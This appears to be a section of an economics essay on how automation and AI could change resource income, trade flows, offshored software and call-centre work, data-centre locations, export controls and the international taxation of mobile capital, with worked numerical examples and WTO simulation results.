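### Oil, ores and land

Some poor countries own natural resources that machines will need. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a country that lived on them alone would need 20 times its population's share of the world's resources to reach the world's average income. If foreigners owned half of the country's resources, it would need 40 times its share, unless it taxed the foreign owners. Trammell and Patel report that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

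AI could also reduce demand for resources, for example by making transport more efficient. Korinek and Stiglitz apply the argument about shirts here. If resources' share of world income fell from 5% to 4%, world output would have to rise by 25% for exporters to earn as much as before. The result would differ by resource, and they expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earths.

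The opposite could happen if machines replace people completely but still need ores and land. In that version of their model, all the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources. Trammell and Patel also expect the resource share to approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time. A government with mines or oil wells can hedge between these outcomes by putting part of today's revenue into foreign shares, as Norway does. It can also raise royalties on foreign-owned mines, since the deposits cannot be moved, though companies may then hesitate to open new ones.

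## Where production, trade and investment would move

Most businesses, unlike mines, can choose where to produce. They compare wages, skills, energy prices, transport costs and taxes, and they want good suppliers nearby and courts they can trust. Poor countries have attracted factories mainly with low wages. If machines do most of the work, wages and skills will matter less and the other considerations more.

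### Two opposing effects on trade

Suppose a firm can make a chair abroad, where labour costs $2 an hour, or near its customers, where it costs $20. Making a chair by hand takes three hours of work and $40 of materials and equipment. Making it abroad adds $8 for shipping, paperwork and coordination. Machines then cut the work to 18 minutes a chair and raise the cost of materials and equipment to $42.

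| How the firm makes the chair | Cost if made abroad | Cost if made at home |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $54.00 | $100.00 |
| Mostly by machine | $50.60 | $48.00 |
| Mostly by machine, after AI halves the cost of distance | $46.60 | $48.00 |
| Entirely by machine, after AI halves the cost of distance | $46.00 | $42.00 |

In the second row, automation brings the work home because the saving on wages no longer covers the $8 for shipping and coordination. In the third, shipping and coordination are cheaper, so the work moves abroad again. Once the chair needs no labour, producing it abroad costs more unless something else is cheaper there. If cheap electricity cut the foreign factory's costs by $5, its chair would cost $41 and again be cheaper than the one made at home.

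Some evidence suggests that AI lowers the cost of trading over long distances. The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *World Trade Report 2025* cites a study which found that automatic translation on eBay increased the quantity of American goods sold to Spanish-speaking Latin America by 17.5%, about as much as if the countries had been 37% closer together. Other savings are harder to judge. In a survey of 158 firms by the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce, 37% of the smaller firms expected AI to cut their communication costs by more than half, compared with 11% of the larger ones.

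Factories may stay where they are to be near suppliers, even when wages are no longer a reason to stay. Firms cluster because they can share skilled workers, specialised parts and ideas. Automation makes sharing workers less important, but an automated factory would still benefit from having its parts makers close by.

### The WTO's simulations

The WTO also simulated how AI could change trade by 2040, compared with a world without AI. In its model, AI lowers the cost of trading, takes over some tasks from workers and makes those tasks more productive. The four scenarios differ in how far poorer countries catch up.

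| Scenario | World trade | GDP of low-income countries | GDP of high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in digital infrastructure persist | +34% | +7.6% | +13.7% |
| Countries that are behind close half the gap | +36% | +11.0% | +12.2% |
| They also get closer to the leaders in using AI | +37% | +15.3% | +12.4% |
| Countries that are weak at producing AI services get better at it | +36% | +11.0% | +12.2% |

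An extra 34–37% in trade over 15 years means that trade grows about two percentage points faster each year. Roughly half of the increase comes from lower trade costs. The rest comes from higher productivity in industries that trade a lot, and from demand for AI services, which a few regions produce and sell to everyone else. Trade in services that firms can deliver online grows most, by about 40%.

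The last row is nearly identical to the second. In the model, learning to use AI well adds much more to a country's income than learning to produce it, which adds very little because the country can import AI services instead.

The WTO's model is a poor guide to full automation, however. In it, AI services make up only about 2% of world output in 2040, and AI takes over about 3% of low-skilled workers' tasks and 7–9% of other workers' tasks. Cheap labour keeps most of its advantage, so the simulations barely test whether automation would bring factories home. The WTO mentions that possibility only briefly. It also warns that if AI services grew faster than it assumes, medium- and high-skilled workers' employment and real wages would fall.

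In the model, even this modest amount of AI raises the cost of using capital by about 14% relative to wages, which benefits the owners of capital. But the model holds the saving rate fixed, and a higher saving rate would make the increase smaller.

### What trade figures for 2026 measure

So far, AI has increased trade mainly because companies are importing the equipment to run it. *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (Keaten, 2026) reports that world trade in goods grew by 3.5% in the first half of 2026, and that chips, servers and similar products accounted for 47% of that growth. The value of trade in these products rose by 16% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and 67% in the first half of 2026. Higher prices probably explain some of the 2026 increase, since memory chips were scarce.

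The boom has surprised forecasters. In March, the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) predicted that goods trade would grow by 1.9% in 2026, but by October the WTO had raised its forecast to 3.9%. Asian economies gained most from the earlier part of the boom, contributing 71% of the growth in the volume of goods trade in 2025.

These figures are weak evidence about where production will end up. A company that imports robots to replace a foreign supplier increases trade in the year it buys them and reduces it every year afterwards.

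### Software and call centres

Exported office work is a better test because firms in India and the Philippines sell much the same work that AI systems now do. The work is delivered over the internet, so shipping costs don't protect any supplier from distant competitors.

AI could help or hurt these exporters. Suppose a client buys 100 hours of programming a month at $40 an hour, and AI cuts the work to 70 hours. If the hourly price stays the same, the exporter's revenue drops from $4,000 to $2,800. Revenue returns to $4,000 only if the client orders about 43% more work, which could happen if cheaper software makes new projects worthwhile. The client might also do the work at home with AI and order nothing.

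India's tech industry was still growing in the year to March 2026. Nasscom, the industry's association, estimates in its release *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) that revenue rose by 6.1% to $315 billion and the number of employees rose by 2.3%, so revenue per employee rose by nearly 4%. Exports rose by 5.6%, Business Standard (2026) reported.

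Hiring figures since then overstate the improvement. The five largest firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The 2025 figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of the five, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. The head of a staffing company told the newspaper that firms were losing experienced people in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support faster than they replaced them. Recent graduates made up most of the net increase in employees.

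Prices are under more obvious pressure. Infosys, another of the five, cut its forecast of revenue growth for the year to 1–2%, partly because clients expected more productivity for their money (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*). Its quarterly revenue rose 10.7% in rupees but only 1.5% at constant exchange rates. BNP Paribas India's review of 15 Indian firms also found that clients were demanding a share of the savings from AI (summarised in IANS, 2026, *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28*).

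Infosys nevertheless kept its operating margin at 21%, so lower prices had not yet reduced its operating profit per rupee of sales. But shares in the 15 firms had fallen by about 23% in 2026 before the autumn results, which suggests that investors were worried about later years. AI may not explain all of this, since some clients were cutting their spending for other reasons.

In the Philippines, outsourcing firms employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025. The workforce was still growing in late 2026, although entry-level opportunities had become a concern, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes revenue that keeps rising while job growth slows. The industry's association expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in 2028, according to *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value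 services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026). That is growth of between 3% and 8% a year, so the forecast covers both a healthy industry and one that is starting to stall.

AI has therefore not ended the trade in office work, but exporters no longer need to hire as many people for each extra dollar of sales. Countries that relied on the industry to employ their graduates could face a shortage of graduate jobs long before its revenue falls. If export revenue fell while foreign clients still needed as much software and customer support, that would be much stronger evidence that AI was moving the work back to the clients' countries.

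AI could also create new exports. A Filipino accountant with good translation software and an AI assistant could work for a Spanish firm without leaving Manila, which the economists Baldwin and Dingel call "telemigration". The WTO notes that this might lower wages or eliminate jobs in rich countries, whose governments could respond by restricting trade in services or requiring firms to keep data in the country.

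### Where the computing goes

Data centres employ few people once they are running, so their locations give an early idea of how investors choose sites when wages hardly matter. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI systems it tracked, and China about 15%. American wages are among the highest in the world, but the country has the largest cloud companies, plenty of energy and investors willing to pay for construction.

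The Gulf states can also offer energy and money. In May 2025 Abu Dhabi announced a campus with American partners that would eventually use five gigawatts. At the earlier figure of about $38 billion a gigawatt, it would cost some $190 billion. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 made the risks of such a site clearer. In the first half of the year, the Middle East's exports of liquefied natural gas fell by 47% and its crude oil exports by nearly a quarter, Keaten reports. A data centre doesn't need ships to carry its output through the Persian Gulf, but it is an expensive target and can't be moved.

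Governments also want computing capacity on their own territory. The European Union plans to build several AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres. The WTO's simulations suggest that producing AI at home would do little for Europe's income, so security is the stronger reason to build them. A country that rents all its computing from abroad could lose access to it in a dispute.

Export controls and investment rules limit the movement of capital more directly. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China, though it has changed the limits several times. American companies have also needed licences to send leading chips to the Gulf. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell its most advanced chip-making machines to China. Since January 2025 American rules have banned some investments in Chinese AI and chip firms and required investors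 to report others.

Export controls on chips could make the return on capital vary widely between countries, even if machines no longer needed workers anywhere. Suppose a chip earns 30% a year in China and 15% in Texas. Without controls, investors would send chips to China until returns were roughly equal. With controls, the gap can last for years, and whoever already owns chips in China collects the difference as a rent.

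### How capital escapes a tax

Low taxes can attract investment too, and a small country has good reason to offer them. Suppose it has $10 billion of capital that earns 10% a year, and it taxes those earnings at 30%. It collects $300 million a year. If it lowers the rate to 5% and attracts $200 billion from abroad, it collects just over $1 billion. If the countries that the capital left also taxed at 30%, they lose $6 billion.

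Trammell and Patel point out that capital can shift between countries without anyone moving existing factories, because owners can build the next one elsewhere. They imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing capital where it is but puts all new investment in the other country. Trammell and Patel say the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if the return is 5%, and within a year if it is 100%.

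If the investor also stops replacing equipment in the high-tax country as it wears out, the move is faster still. The time needed is

t = ln(1.5) / ln((1 + r) / (1 − d))

where r is the return after depreciation and d is the fraction of the capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

| Return after depreciation | No depreciation | 10% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years | 2.6 years | 1 year |
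| 20% | 2.2 years | 17 months | 9 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

At the 30% rate from the graphics-chip study that Trammell and Patel cite, computing capacity could move within a year even at today's ordinary returns. Governments may therefore have trouble taxing data centres well before full automation. The table assumes that the other country has enough electricity and building sites, and that export controls don't restrict the move.

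Today, an investor who builds a car factory in a low-tax country with a small population will struggle to staff it. Trammell and Patel expect that limit to disappear when robot factories can operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space, where no country has an obvious right to tax them. For countries competing for capital, the tax rate that raises the most revenue would then be even lower than it is now.

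A government could avoid part of the problem by taxing people on all the capital they own, wherever it is, because people care more about where they live than about where their capital is. But such a tax would require other countries to share information about their investors, and the richest owners could still emigrate.

### Why agreement gets harder

The more easily capital moves, the more important it is for countries to agree on how to tax it. Trammell and Patel fear that such an agreement will also become harder to enforce. Most tax havens have small economies because they have small populations, so the rest of the world can punish them without much economic harm to itself. Under full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the rest of the world. If its capital started at 1% of the world's total and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 10%, it would have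 more than half after about 28 years. By then it might be strong enough to threaten the countries that wanted to punish it.

AI might help enforce an agreement by catching governments that break it and making threats of punishment more credible, but Trammell and Patel call this hope "tenuous".

The global minimum tax is the best test of tax coordination so far. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinational companies with yearly revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. Many of these countries began collecting the tax in 2024. If a subsidiary pays only 5% in a tax haven, the parent company's country can collect the other 10%. The haven then gains nothing by keeping its rate low, so it has a reason to collect the money itself. Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates introduced 15% taxes on large multinationals in 2025.

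The global minimum tax shows that coordination can work even on tax havens. But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. Each country can still collect the minimum tax on profits earned within its borders. The exemption covers most of the leading AI companies outside China. The United States obtained it by threatening to retaliate, which is more or less what Trammell and Patel fear a country with a great deal of capital would do.

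The rules also treat automated production generously. A company may exclude profit equal to a percentage of its payroll and a percentage of the value of its buildings and equipment. Both percentages will eventually be 5%. A robot factory with $10 billion of equipment could then exclude $500 million a year, which is all of its profit if it earns 5% on that equipment and a quarter if it earns 20%.

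Export controls could give governments a stronger means of enforcement. As long as a few countries make all the advanced chips and the machines that print them, those countries could refuse to supply a tax haven. They would all have to agree to do this before the haven could make its own chips and machines.
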